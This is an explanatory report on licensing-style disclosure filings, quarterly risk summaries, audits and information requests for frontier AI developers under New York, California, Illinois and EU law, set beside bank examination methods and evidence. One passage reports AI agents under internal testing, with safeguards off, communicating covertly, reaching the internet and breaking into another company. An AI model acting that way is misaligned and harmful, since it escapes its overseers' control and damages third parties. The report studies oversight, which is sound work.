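# License Renewal and Supervisory Questionnaires as Tools for Overseeing Deployed AI

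## What are license renewals and supervisory questionnaires, and which AI laws use them?

Governments use license renewals and supervisory questionnaires to oversee firms that are already in business. A license is permission to do something that would be unlawful without it, and an authority can refuse it, attach conditions to it or withdraw it. Renewal requires the holder to apply or file again after a fixed term to keep operating. A supervisory questionnaire is a set of written questions that a public body requires a firm to answer, either before an inspection or without one. Regulators in banking, insurance, medicine and transport have long used these tools, and lawmakers are now applying them to AI. From January 1, 2027, New York will require the largest AI developers to file a statement and renew it at least every two years, Illinois will require one every year, and the European Union's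 AI Act provides for certificates that expire. American insurance regulators have written a questionnaire about insurers' use of AI.

License renewals and supervisory questionnaires both rely largely on what firms report about themselves. A form due every two years might reveal facts that a regulator would otherwise miss, but firms might also resubmit their previous answers with only the date changed.

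Registration is a duty to file information with an authority, which does not judge whether the filer is fit to operate. A registration fails only if the form is incomplete or contains lies. Registration is easy to confuse with licensing, because in both cases a firm fills in a form and may break the law if it operates without the one it needs. New York's own statutes use the terms loosely. The provision on "unlicensed" acts in Public.Law's *N.Y. Financial Services Law Section 408-A* covers missing registrations, charters and accreditations as well as missing licenses. Licensing differs because the authority does judge fitness. For example, a firm that wants to become a licensed lender in New York must submit an independent investigator's report on the applicant's personal and financial background. Under the rule in Justia's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*, the superintendent who heads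 the state's Department of Financial Services uses that report to decide whether the applicant has the necessary "financial responsibility, experience, character and general fitness".

A supervisor is a public body with continuing powers to demand information from a firm and order changes. In an examination, its staff conduct a structured review of the firm and check its statements against records, samples and interviews. Some supervisors use continuous supervision, in which a standing team has regular access to a firm, either instead of reviews at fixed dates or in addition to them.

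### Statement, attestation, verification, decision

Suppose a company running a chatbot tells its supervisor that when its safety filter flags a conversation, staff always review it within 24 hours. The company is best placed to know whether this is true, but so far the supervisor has only the company's statement.

Now the company's head of compliance signs a form certifying that the statement is correct. This is an attestation, a signed statement by a firm or its officer that something is true or that the firm has followed a rule. The signature gives the supervisor somebody to hold responsible, which may make the signer more careful, but it adds no information about the conversations.

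Verification means checking a statement against evidence that its author does not control. Here an examiner might select 200 flagged conversations from the company's logs and compare the time of each flag with the time of each review. An auditor who only confirms that the company's review policy contains the 24-hour promise has done a much weaker check, because it doesn't show whether the company keeps that promise.

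Finally, an authority renews the license, refuses it, adds a condition or imposes a fine. It can make this decision after thorough verification or simply because it received a completed form. Outsiders can't tell the difference, since either way the firm's name ends up on a list.

People often treat these four acts as one. A news report that a company "was certified" may mean that its own officer signed a statement, that an outsider tested something, or that a government approved something. The confusion matters most when the statement is boilerplate, meaning standard text that would read the same whether or not the practice it describes existed. For example, an officer can honestly sign the statement "We take a risk-based approach to reviewing flagged content," and an examiner would struggle to find a log that contradicts it.

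### What a deployed AI system consists of

AI adds a difficulty for supervisors because the system they oversee keeps changing. A deployed AI system consists of a trained network, called the model, and the instructions, tools, safeguards and monitoring used with it. The instructions set the model's role, the tools let it search the web or move money, the safeguards block certain requests or outputs, and the monitoring lets people notice when something has gone wrong. Any of these can change without the others. A material change is one large enough that an earlier filing or finding no longer describes the firm or the system, and it matters a good deal who decides when one has happened.

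More than one company usually shapes the system. If a bank buys access to a model and builds a customer assistant on it, the developer controls the model and some of the safeguards, while the bank writes the instructions and connects the assistant to customers' accounts. The EU's AI Act gives duties to both the developer, which it calls the provider, and the bank, which it calls the deployer. The American state laws give duties only to the developer.

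Those laws single out frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the final text of the New York law, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a "large frontier developer" as a company that has trained or begun to train such a model and that, with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The computing total includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications by the developer. Giving a system new instructions or a new tool requires no training, so it adds nothing to the total, even when it changes what the system can do far more than fine-tuning would.

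The Act requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. But a large developer defines for itself, in its own published framework, how it determines whether a modification is substantial enough to require a report.

### New York's section 1428, clause by clause

Section 1428 of the General Business Law is the part of the RAISE Act that looks most like licensing. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) contains the version that takes effect on January 1, 2027.

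Under its first subdivision, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in New York, in whole or in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the costs. This applies even to a company that has released nothing to the public, if it develops or operates its model in the state.

The second subdivision deals with form and renewal. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if ownership of the model changes hands or if there is "a material change to the information reported" in the last filing. (Some law-firm summaries leave out this last trigger.) On a quick reading the trigger seems to solve the problem of systems that change between filings. It does not, or not yet, because it is tied to the information in the filing, and the third subdivision lists what that information is:

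- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- its principal address and the address of each office in New York;
- its owners, which for a privately held company means everyone with a stake of five percent or more, now or in the past five years, and for a listed company only holders of fifty percent or more;
- a first, second and third contact person, the first of whom answers inquiries from the government.

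A developer could supply everything on this list without naming any of its models. It would have to renew if it moved its headquarters, but switching off half its safeguards would change nothing on the list. Under the ownership rule, a publicly traded company without a majority shareholder would have nobody to name.

The office that receives the filings can change this. Section 1428 provides that the statement "shall contain all the information required by the office", and the law firm Davis Polk reads this as a power to demand more than the four items. The office may also write regulations. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes this power as extending to "additional reporting or publication requirements to facilitate safety and transparency". So the office could add a questionnaire about models, safeguards and monitoring to the filing. A material change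 to any of the answers would then trigger renewal, because it would be a material change to the information reported. The value of section 1428 depends largely on whether the office takes that step.

Under the fourth subdivision, large frontier developers pay pro rata shares of the direct and indirect costs of administering the Act. The section does not specify whether the department should divide these costs by revenue, computing power, or some other measure.

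The fifth subdivision lets the office, after notice and a hearing, impose a civil penalty of $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file or fails to correct false information, plus any assessments it owes. A full year of penalties comes to $365,000, which is about 0.07 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Section 1428 itself lists only monetary sanctions, but other penalties can be added. Wiley reads the attorney general's larger penalties, described below, as covering failure to file the disclosure statement. The sixth and last subdivision requires the office to publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details.

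The section has the form of a license but mostly the content of a registration. Its first subdivision makes it unlawful to operate without a current filing, as a license would. But the section gives the office no standard of fitness to apply and no ground for rejecting a complete and truthful filing, whereas the same department's lending rule includes both an outside report and a judgment of character. The filing contains a statement by the firm. The section provides for no outside check and does not require an officer's signature, although the office could add one when it prescribes the form. The office decides only whether the filing has been submitted, is correct and has been paid for. The drafters seem to have thought of it as registration, since they used that word, apparently by mistake, at the end of the clause on listed companies.

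New York's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, part of the Department of Financial Services, opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office got its first full-time employee only in September, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

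### False statements and the larger penalties

The RAISE Act has heavier provisions outside section 1428, but they differ between the original and amended versions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the original Act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, and the amendment cut these limits to $1 million and $3 million. The amendment also replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with the $500 million revenue test. The original version never took effect, so summaries from 2025 that give the higher penalties are out of date.

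The attorney general can seek these penalties in court when a large frontier developer fails to publish or send in a document that the Act requires, fails to report a serious incident, breaks its own safety framework, or makes a forbidden false statement. The framework is a published account of how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Because the company writes the framework, it largely sets the standard the state can hold it to,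 and it can make violations harder to establish by writing the framework vaguely.

The Act bars every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not mislead about whether it follows its framework. Neither ban covers statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Davis Polk points to a gap in enforcement, which the Act's text confirms for smaller companies. The attorney general's penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a developer below the revenue threshold faces no penalty under the Act for breaking the ban on misleading statements about risk.

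This ban probably does more than the filing rule to make large developers' statements worth reading, because a developer that lies risks a seven-figure penalty. But it works only on statements definite enough to be false. The Act does not provide for routine checks, so the attorney general would have to learn of a false statement from an incident, an employee or a journalist. Morrison Foerster notes that New York's law, unlike California's, has no whistleblower protections. The attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the Act on November 17, 2026, and EconoTimes reported that the unit was still hiring.

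### Recurring summaries of risk from internal use

A second recurring duty, in section 1422 of the RAISE Act, concerns safety more directly. Every three months, a large frontier developer must send the office a summary of "any assessment" it has made of the catastrophic risk that internal use of its models could create. Internal use means the company's own use of a model, often before release. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, says this deserves attention because developers often run stronger models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Narayan recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a group of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, with the usual safeguards off. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, got onto the internet and together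 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under a law whose reporting duties began at public release, the regulator would have had no filings about that model.

California's law, SB 53, which has applied since January 1, 2026, contains nearly the same duty, with the state's Office of Emergency Services as the recipient. Both laws allow another "reasonable schedule" in place of three months, but a developer in California specifies that schedule and informs the office in writing, while a developer in New York must request it and the New York office must agree.

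The office receives a company's own summary of its own assessment. The New York text does not require developers to attach the assessment or answer a common set of questions, so two developers may send summaries that nobody can compare. Read literally, "any assessment" also leaves a company little to send in a quarter when it has made none, although its framework must describe how it assesses these risks. Section 1422 requires the office to review incident reports but not the summaries. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law for good reason, since a candid account of a model's dangerous abilities could help an attacker, but this also prevents outside researchers from noticing when a company sends the same text every quarter. The office may share summaries with other public bodies, including the attorney general.

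Illinois has gone further than either state. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires a disclosure statement and quarterly summaries much like New York's. It also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the most significant difference among the three laws.

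| | New York (RAISE Act) | California (SB 53) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement | Renewal every two years or on material change | None | Yearly renewal |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or as the office agrees | Every three months, or as the developer specifies | Every three months, or as the agency agrees |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
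| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes how the audit will work. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, though the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. The report must say whether the company has "substantially complied" with the Act, and a lead auditor signs it. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general then receive a redacted copy. This is the only one of the three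 state laws that requires an outside check, and how much gets checked will depend on whether auditors test the company's practices or mostly read its documents. Latham & Watkins expect qualified auditors to be scarce at first. They also raise the possibility that federal rules could eventually substitute for the state ones, now that President Trump has ordered a voluntary government review of new frontier models, but no such rules exist yet.

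### Certificates and information requests in the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act has something closer to a true renewal. Before selling an AI system classed as high-risk, a provider must show that it meets requirements such as those for data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. In some cases the provider needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organization designated by a member state. Under Article 44, these certificates last at most five years for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, and four years for the other high-risk uses, listed in Annex III. To extend a certificate, the provider must apply and the notified body must reassess the system. If the body finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it can suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem in time. A substantial modification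 requires a new assessment even if the certificate has not expired.

On paper this tool contains all four acts, though unusually a private body makes the decision. Few high-risk AI systems need it. Under Article 43, the provider of most systems listed in Annex III assesses its own system and signs a declaration of conformity. This covers AI that screens job applicants, grades students, scores borrowers or helps to run power grids. No notified body takes part, so there is no certificate to expire. The main exception is biometrics, such as remote face recognition. A provider of these systems may assess itself if it has fully applied the official European technical standards. If it has not, or if those standards do not exist, it must go to an outside body. AI inside regulated products follows the procedure for the product, which for many medical devices involves a notified body.

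Under the 2024 text, the rules for Annex III systems were to apply from August 2, 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. A four-year certificate issued at the end of 2027 would first come up for renewal in late 2031, so for some years nobody will be able to judge from experience whether these renewals find problems.

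General-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers make, come under separate rules in the Act, which require no certificate but include something closer to a questionnaire. Article 91 lets the European Commission require a provider to hand over the technical documentation that the Act obliges it to keep, along with any further information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, specify the information it wants and set a deadline. A provider that ignores the request, or that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2, 2026.

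The Commission has no fixed schedule for information requests under Article 91 and sends one when it has a reason to. This makes it harder for a company to prepare a standard answer in advance, but it also means that a company may hear nothing for years. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself, with access through the provider's interfaces or to the source code, and to appoint independent experts to do the work. This gives the request its force, because a provider drafting its reply knows that somebody may later test the model against it. By contrast, a developer that files in Albany will have its name put on a list.

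The names of these instruments are a poor guide to what they do. New York's filing can make it unlawful to operate, yet it requires no information about any model. The Commission's letter can lead to a test, though it permits and forbids nothing. Renewals and questionnaires in AI, banking and medicine are better compared by which of the four acts they contain: a firm states something, an officer signs for it, an outsider checks it, and an authority decides something as a result.

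## How does an examiner turn a questionnaire into evidence?

Even a signed questionnaire needs to be verified, and bank supervisors have detailed procedures for doing so. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the U.S. agency that charters and supervises national banks, publishes the handbooks its examiners use, so anyone can read which tests go with which questions.

### Planning and the request letter

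Suppose a national bank has doubled its small-business lending in two years. The OCC must conduct a full on-site examination every 12 months, or every 18 months if it is a smaller bank that qualifies. Sanneh (2026) reported in *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle* that up to 188 community banks might qualify for the longer interval under a new housing law.

Under the OCC's *Bank Supervision Process* (2018), the agency's central guide for examiners, the examiner-in-charge starts planning before the cycle begins and writes a strategy for the bank that sets out what to review, how deeply and with how many staff days. Most of the effort goes to the areas of highest risk, which here would be the new loans, since fast growth can outpace a bank's checks on borrowers. Examiners should still test some transactions in low-risk areas from time to time to confirm that the main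 controls work there too.

The examiner then reads past reports, audit findings and customer complaints, and asks the bank's managers what has changed in its operations, controls and staff. Next, the examiner sends a letter requesting documents, which for this bank might include the lending policy, a year of board minutes, and a file listing every loan with its balance and payment record. The examiner analyzes the material the bank sends, decides which colleague will cover which area, and opens the examination with a meeting to explain its scope and confirm which employees will be available.

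In every supervisory cycle, examiners must reach a minimum set of conclusions about a bank, which the OCC calls the core assessment. If they find serious weaknesses, or expect to, they add expanded procedures, which can include detailed questionnaires. If they still doubt the bank's controls or records, they can use verification procedures to test whether assets exist and whether the books are reliable.

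### One question and its test

The OCC's *Internal Control Questionnaires and Verification Procedures* (2007) covers 35 areas of banking, from cash to computer systems, and provides questions and tests for most of them. The 2018 guide still refers examiners to it. An examiner uses documents and conversations with managers to answer the questions for one area, then rates the bank's internal controls in that area as good, medium or bad.

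Some of the questions concern charged-off loans, the ones a bank has written off as losses. One begins, "Are all loans charged off reviewed and approved by the board of directors", and because any bank can answer yes, the examiner should expect to see the approvals in the minutes of board meetings.

For the attached test, the examiner compares the total in the bank's ledger of charged-off loans with the total deducted from its reserve for loan losses. A difference could reveal loans missing from the ledger. The examiner also selects some loans, reads their supporting documents, checks the minutes for the directors' approval, and writes to the borrowers to confirm the debts. The letters must not reveal that the bank has charged off the loans.

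The letters matter because the bank writes its own minutes but doesn't control what borrowers reply. A loan officer who had been pocketing a customer's repayments could hide the theft by getting the loan written off. Suppose the examiner selects 30 loans and finds approvals for 22. The other eight approvals might be missing only because the minutes were careless. But if three of the borrowers write back that they have been paying every month, the problem is much more serious than poor record-keeping and may be theft.

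Examiners can use their judgment to choose loans that look suspicious, or choose loans at random to estimate how common a problem is across the whole ledger. The OCC has a separate booklet on both methods.

The part on computer systems covers a problem similar to that of AI systems that keep changing. One question is whether the bank's policy requires it to install improvements in "a controlled change environment". To test this, the examiner picks extra projects from the bank's development plan and checks whether each one went through approval, testing and the other stages the bank's method requires. Examiners also ask the people who use the system where its data comes from and where it goes, and they ask experienced employees whether they think the system works. Staff might not know these things even if a manual describes them perfectly.

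The bank's own staff, directors or auditors usually run these tests. Examiners run them when serious concerns remain, when managers restrict access to records, or when the bank has left major deficiencies uncorrected since the last examination. They can also direct the bank to hire an outside firm. So at a bank that looks healthy, a "yes" about charged-off loans may rest on the work of the bank's own auditors. Under the OCC's *Internal and External Audits*, examiners review a sample of the internal auditors' working papers in every cycle to decide how far to rely on the auditors' work.

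Examiners largely use their own judgment to decide when to investigate further. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, which recommends supervision for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, defines supervision as the combination of this discretion with the power to gather information. It also warns that governments should use supervision only where nothing else would work, because discretion carries risks. But discretion has a clear benefit for questionnaires, because a firm that can't predict which answers an examiner will test has reason to take care over all of them.

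### Findings, rating and follow-up

When the work is done, the examiner-in-charge discusses the findings with the bank's managers, who can dispute them or clear up misunderstandings. The board later receives a written report, with a page for the directors to sign.

If the bank has to correct something, the examiners issue a "matter requiring attention", a written finding less severe than a formal enforcement action. Each one describes a single concern, its cause, its possible consequences, the correction the OCC expects, and management's commitment to make it. The commitment includes a deadline and the name of the person responsible.

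In 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, made these findings harder to issue. Under their new rule, described in the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), examiners may issue a matter requiring attention only for a violation of banking law or for an imprudent practice that has materially damaged the bank's finances, or could reasonably be expected to damage them or to put the deposit insurance fund at material risk. The rule took effect on November 2, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). For lesser weaknesses, examiners may offer "supervisory observations", which don't oblige the bank to do anything.

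Under this rule, eight approvals missing from the board minutes would probably not be enough. The examiner would have to connect them to likely losses or to a serious violation, such as theft by an insider. The OCC's new manual, *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), puts material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. This pushes examiners to look for evidence of what happened rather than tidy paperwork, which is mostly good. But it also makes early warnings harder to act on, because a weak control can show up in the paperwork long before it shows up in the accounts.

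The examiners also give the bank a CAMELS rating, named after its six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Each component and the bank as a whole are scored from 1, the best, to 5. A poor rating brings closer supervision. Examiners score most components largely from financial figures, but they judge management partly from policies, answers and interviews, and people disagree about how much that judgment should count. Rossi (2026), in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, objected that a proposal to reduce scrutiny of management would make supervisors miss clear signs of future trouble. Scott (2026), in *In the CAMELS system, the problem is measurement, not management*, wanted regulators to agree on the evidence and metrics for judging managers. On December 4 the FFIEC (2026), a council of federal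 and state banking regulators, announced a final revision that ties the ratings more closely to a bank's financial condition. The OCC's examiners will keep using the existing version until the agency adopts a new one, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

Examiners then follow up on each matter requiring attention, normally every quarter. They may close the matter once they have validated that the bank made the correction and that it works. If the bank's internal auditors have a satisfactory rating and have already validated the correction, examiners must rely substantially on their work. The 2018 guide had examiners confirm that corrections were "effective and sustainable", but the 2026 manual forbids them to keep a matter open just to see whether the correction lasts. If the problem comes back within three years, they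 can issue a new finding marked as a repeat.

### What an unverified answer can still do

Examiners test only some answers, so the others need to be useful without testing. One use is to help examiners decide what to investigate. When the answer to one of the OCC's questions is "no", the examiner should explain it briefly and decide how it affects the tests that follow. A "no" is usually more believable than a "yes", because banks have little reason to report weaknesses they don't have. An answer that conflicts with a customer complaint or an audit report is also a good lead.

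A signed answer also commits a named officer. A head of lending who has signed a statement that the board approves every charge-off cannot easily claim later that she knew nothing about that practice.

A false answer can become evidence of a crime once it is on file. Under the U.S. Code's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation transactions* (2019), anyone who knowingly makes a false statement to influence the FDIC faces up to 30 years in prison, a fine of up to $1 million, or both. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Book, Report, or Statement*, an archived page from a manual for prosecutors, cites a 1940 ruling that an FDIC questionnaire signed by a bank officer counts as a report of the bank, so a false answer is a false entry. That ruling alone is weak support, because the Supreme Court later granted a rehearing and vacated an order in the case.

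At Wells Fargo, a memo made a deception punishable, but the guilty plea came eight years later. Employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. Courthouse News reported that Carrie Tolstedt, the former head of the retail bank, helped prepare the memo in 2015, knowing it would go to the OCC, and that it did not disclose how many employees the bank had fired. In 2023 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California announced that she had agreed to plead guilty to obstructing a bank examination. An examiner who asks directly for the number of dismissals leaves less room for this kind of omission, because the bank then has to give the figure, refuse, or invent one.

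Standard questions also let a supervisor compare firms with each other and with their own past answers. Suppose nine banks report that their boards sent back between 2 and 10 percent of proposed charge-offs, and a tenth reports that its board has never sent back any. The tenth bank may have good loan officers, but the examiner now has a reason to read its board's minutes. Asking only whether the board reviews charge-offs would not have revealed this difference, because all ten banks would have said yes.

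### What makes a question informative

An answer is evidence of a practice only if a company without the practice would have trouble giving it. Suppose that 70 out of 100 companies test changes to their AI systems. When a supervisor asks whether they test, all 70 say yes, but so do 27 of the other 30. A company that says yes then has a 72 percent chance of being one that tests (70 out of 97), barely above the 70 percent chance before the supervisor asked. Suppose instead that the supervisor asks for the dated results of the latest test, and that all 70 send them but only three of the others manage a convincing fake. A company that sends results then has a 96 percent chance of being one that tests (70 out of 73).

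An examiner can get this effect by asking for a number, a dated record or an example. A number should cover a fixed period and come with a total for comparison, since "412 tests" means little unless the examiner knows how many changes the team made. A dated record is hard to produce afterwards without forging it. An example might be the last change that failed its test and what the team did about it. People who invent such an example may contradict each other when the examiner interviews them separately.

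The OCC's own questions vary a good deal by this standard. In the part on computer systems, almost any bank would say yes to "Is the policy or practice reviewed and updated regularly?" Later, the examiner asks whether anyone has audited the system in the past two years. If so, the examiner reviews the audit's scope, its findings and management's response. If not, the examiner interviews the managers of the audit department about their plans. The former Office of Thrift Supervision's *Internal Audit Questionnaire* (2002), which is no longer in force, has boxes for yes and no, but short follow-ups improve some of its questions. After asking whether the internal auditor balances and confirms certain items, the examiner asks "How often?" and "On a surprise basis?"

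Questions that a company can answer with a policy document produce much weaker evidence, because the answer can be boilerplate. An examiner still needs the policies to know what the company has promised before checking whether it does it.

Demanding questions can make a small firm with good habits but poor records look worse than a careless firm with a tidy log. Precise questions also tend to reveal only the problems their writers thought of, so it helps to add a few open ones, such as "What went wrong last year that you had not expected?"

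### Rewriting one question in four steps

Suppose a company runs a customer-service assistant that can issue refunds, and a supervisor asks the company, "Do you test changes to your AI system before release?"

The company can answer the question as written with one word. A dishonest company that tests nothing can say yes, and the examiner can't tell. A careless company can also say yes in good faith. Perhaps its engineers run tests when they switch to a new model but don't think of rewording the assistant's instructions as a "change", even though new wording might lead the assistant to approve refunds it used to refuse.

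The supervisor could ask for the company's written policy on testing changes. This would give the examiner specific promises to check, and the policy might turn out to cover only new models. But the policy can't prove that the company follows it, because a dishonest company can have a chatbot write an excellent one the same day, and a careless company can send one that was written in good faith but that its engineers stopped following a year ago.

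An examiner would get better evidence by asking for a list of every change to the model, instructions, tools, safeguards and monitoring that the company released between January 1 and June 30. For each change, the company would give the release date, the test date and result, and the name of the person who approved it. It would also report how many changes failed their tests and were never released. A company without records would have to invent dozens of entries, each a specific false statement with a person's name attached. A dishonest company could still leave out untested changes or fill in test dates afterwards. A less obvious problem is that a careless company might compile the list from its testing records, which would leave out any change it hadn't tested.

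Finally, the examiner chooses which changes to check. The examiner gets access to the system that puts changes into service, draws a sample from the releases recorded there, and asks for the original test output for each one. The examiner can then compare the time of each test with the time of release, and ask the engineer who ran it what would have counted as a failure. Comparing the release records with the company's list would also expose omissions, much as a bank examiner compares the ledger of charged-off loans with the accounts.

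To cheat at this point, a company would have to alter its release records or make changes outside the system that records them, and several employees would probably know. A careless company could still pass if its tests are so easy that nothing fails them. It might also be unaware of changes an outside supplier makes to the model. A sample can miss a rare lapse, so the examiner has to decide how many changes to check and which technical records to trust.

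A supervisor can request the list from every company with little effort, but checking a sample takes skilled staff and access to the company's systems. It would make sense to require the list from every company and check samples at a few, without announcing in advance which ones.

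## How well has bank supervision worked?

Economists can test bank examinations more rigorously than most kinds of inspection, because American banks leave a record when they correct their financial reports. Every quarter, each bank reports hundreds of figures on its loans, losses and capital in a "call report". If it later finds that a figure was wrong, it files a revision, and researchers can check whether an examiner visited between the two filings.

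On the whole, this research supports examination. Banks correct their figures after examiners visit, and they took far more risk in the one well-documented case where supervision nearly disappeared. But federal and state examiners often rate the same bank differently, ratings go out of date within months, and supervisors sometimes take too long to act on serious problems they find.

### Do banks correct their figures after an examination?

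A bank that expects some borrowers to default must set money aside for the losses. This provision reduces its reported profit and capital, so a bank in trouble is tempted to set aside too little. *Loss Underreporting and the Auditing Role of Bank Exams* (Gunther and Moore, 2002) looked for signs of such underreporting in 25,514 year-end call reports from 1996 to 1998. It compared the figures banks first reported with those on file in May 2000, and grouped the banks by when examiners next arrived.

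| First examination after the year-end report | Banks that revised capital down | Banks that revised capital up |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 6.3% | 2.3% |
| Second quarter | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| Third quarter | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| Fourth quarter | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| None that year | 2.8% | 2.1% |

Only downward revisions to capital clearly became more common when banks were examined. If examinations merely prompted banks to tidy their paperwork, upward revisions should have become more common too. Among banks whose overall rating examiners lowered in the first quarter, 18.2 percent revised their capital down.

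Examinations may not have caused these revisions, because examiners visit weak banks sooner and weak banks might have revised their figures anyway. To address this, Gunther and Moore used the examination schedule. The rules required an examination every 12 or 18 months, so some banks were due for one early in the year because of the date of their last one. Using only this difference in timing, they estimated that an examination in the first half of the year raised the chance of an upward revision to provisions by between 1.3 and 2.1 percentage points. This is a large effect relative to the share of all reports that had such a revision, which was only about 1.3 percent.

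Banks that raised their provisions after an examination did so by an average of more than 0.6 percent of their assets, or about half of what a typical bank earned in a year. The effect also appeared at banks rated 1 or 2, the best ratings on the scale. This matters because supervisors visit those banks less often and rely more on what the banks report.

Still, about 94 percent of the banks that examiners visited in the first quarter did not revise their capital down. Their figures may have been right, the examiners may have missed something, or the banks may have put the correction into their next report instead. We can't distinguish these explanations by counting revisions. Banks also had few losses to hide from 1996 to 1998, which were calm years for them.

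*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) covers a much longer period, including the 2008 financial crisis. It uses confidential records of more than 200,000 examinations of around 10,000 banks between 2000 and 2023. About 550 of those banks failed. For the years after 2007, the data also show revisions month by month. The chance that a bank revised its income or capital figures rose slightly in the two months before an examination, jumped when the examination began, and returned to normal about six months later. The small early rise suggests that some banks corrected their figures because they knew an examination was coming.

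Examinations mattered most at the weakest banks. In a quarter following an examination, a bank within a year of failure had a 30 percent chance of revising its capital down and a 2 percent chance of revising it up. Correia and colleagues calculate that revisions after examinations can explain up to half of the fall in failing banks' capital over their last five years, so much of the decline appeared in their public accounts only after examiners had looked at the loans.

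The outsider's strictness also matters. Costello, Granja and Weber (2019), in *Do Strict Regulators Increase the Transparency of Banks?*, measured the strictness of each state's regulator by comparing its ratings with those that federal regulators gave the same banks. Banks under stricter state regulators were more likely to restate their call reports. The effect was strongest in the periods before downturns, when supervisors might be expected to go easy for fear of starting a panic. According to Chicago Booth's summary of the research, *Would Stricter Regulators Prevent the Next Financial Crisis?*, the effect became statistically significant in 2007, when the first signs of the housing crisis appeared, and was weaker after 2008, when even lenient regulators seem to have been paying attention.

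### What happened when the supervisors left

These studies show that examiners correct banks' reports, but they don't show whether having examiners changes how banks behave. Testing that would require removing the supervisors from one region without changing the rules. Something close to this happened by accident in 1983.

At the time, regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and lent mostly for houses. In September 1983, the bank in Little Rock, Arkansas, which covered five states including Texas, moved to Dallas at short notice and offered its staff poor relocation packages. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) reports that 37 of the 48 employees in its supervision division quit. Only two of those who stayed were field staff, and they split almost 500 thrifts between them.

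A separate staff of federal examiners lost fewer people, but those examiners mostly checked financial records for technical compliance. They could not judge what a thrift's assets were worth or tell it to correct anything; those were the supervisors' jobs. Examinations per thrift also fell by 28 percent, and many went from taking several days to taking less than one.

Kandrac and Schlusche compared federally chartered thrifts in the district with those elsewhere, which were subject to the same rules. After the move, the district's thrifts shifted an extra 3.5 percent of their assets, on average, into risky real estate investments, and by the end of 1985 the difference was more than 7 percent. Thrifts then had capital of only about 3.5 percent of assets, so losing half of that extra 7 percent could have wiped out an average thrift. The district's thrifts also grew 15 to 21 percent faster than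 the others.

Little of this showed in their filings. Reported capital ratios in the district rose by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points relative to thrifts elsewhere. But when Kandrac and Schlusche removed goodwill and other items that thrifts could use to inflate the ratio, they found that capital had fallen by about one point. A supervisor who read only the reports would have concluded that these thrifts were getting safer.

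Much of the district was oil country, and oil prices were falling, so the economists checked whether oil explained the results. It doesn't seem to. Thrifts in Arkansas, which had little oil, took on more risk than thrifts in neighboring Missouri, which had just as little oil but a different supervisor. Commercial banks in the district, which also had other supervisors, showed no similar change.

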